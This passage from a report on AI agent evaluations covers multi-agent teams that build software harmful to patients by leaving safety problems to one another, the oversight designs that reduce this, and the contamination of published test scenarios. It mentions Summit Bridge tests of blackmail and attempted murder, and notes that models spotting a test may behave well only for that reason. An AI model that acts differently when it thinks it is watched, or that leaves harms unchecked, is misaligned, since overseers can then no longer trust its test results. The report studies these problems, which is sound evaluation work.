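| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
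| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

The strongest model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Testing a single agent, or a team on a single task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on a different task.

The researchers then changed how the agents were organised. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped in most cases. The most reliable design combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap on the news task.

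The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it if they did notice. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, averaged over the models. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The behaviour labels may be biased because the AI model that assigned them had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. The pattern was much weaker on the news task.

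The safety score also rewards only caution. Software that treated everybody would catch every case but ruin the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aim for the single agent's score instead of the highest possible one. That is sensible if the single agent strikes the right balance, but they didn't ask doctors whether it does.

The result matches common experience of office work, and Gaube and colleagues found the same weakness on paper in the oversight of a hiring system. But agreement with common sense doesn't show that AI teams predict how human teams behave. Eight copies of one model share blind spots, have no careers to protect and don't get tired. All the models were also versions of Claude.

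These artificial offices are useful for narrowing the choice of oversight designs. Westmere could try a dozen designs on AI agents in a week, drop the ones that fail badly, and test the best two with real caseworkers. A design that fails with agents might still work with people, so Westmere should keep any that its staff have good reason to think will work.

### When the scenario is already in the training data

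Anthropic released the code for Summit Bridge so that others could repeat the test, but publishing a scenario can also spoil it. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a later model may have been trained on the scenario's files, the answer key, and articles about how earlier models behaved. It may then find the planted faults from memory, or recognise the plot and what is being tested, and behave well for that reason.

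The Summit Bridge scenarios lost much of their value within months. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results from an expanded set of them because the model's output so often identified the situation as a test. Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. Nobody has shown that this happened because text about the scenarios had leaked into the training data. Blackmail and attempted murder are unusual events in an office, and a model could treat them as signs of a test without having been trained on such text. Either way, new names would not have fixed the test, because the set already contained many variants, all based on the same three stories.

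This problem has some partial remedies. Designers can keep a second folder offline, built the same way but with different faults. If a model finds 90% of the faults in the published folder and 60% in the private one, and people find the two equally hard, the difference may be due to memory. Designers can also put a unique string in every file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data, though this works only if developers do so. A report can also give the date each test was written, as OpenAI's system card for Astra now does for tests built after training.

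A model may recognise the real events behind a folder even if the folder has never been online. Westmere's faults come from Robodebt, and a current model has probably read a good deal about the inquiry into it. If it plays the compliance officer, it may look for lost appeals and missing legal advice because it knows what went wrong in such cases, whereas a newly hired officer would not.

A quick check, similar to the one Westmere's designers ran on a human outsider, is to give the model the organisation profile, the SOPs and a list of case numbers, but none of the records, and ask it to pick the 40 faulty cases. Guessing would find about eight. A model that finds thirty has seen the answers. A model that finds eight but names all four kinds of fault hasn't memorised the folder, though its score on the scenario will still overstate how well it would detect a fault that no inquiry has described.
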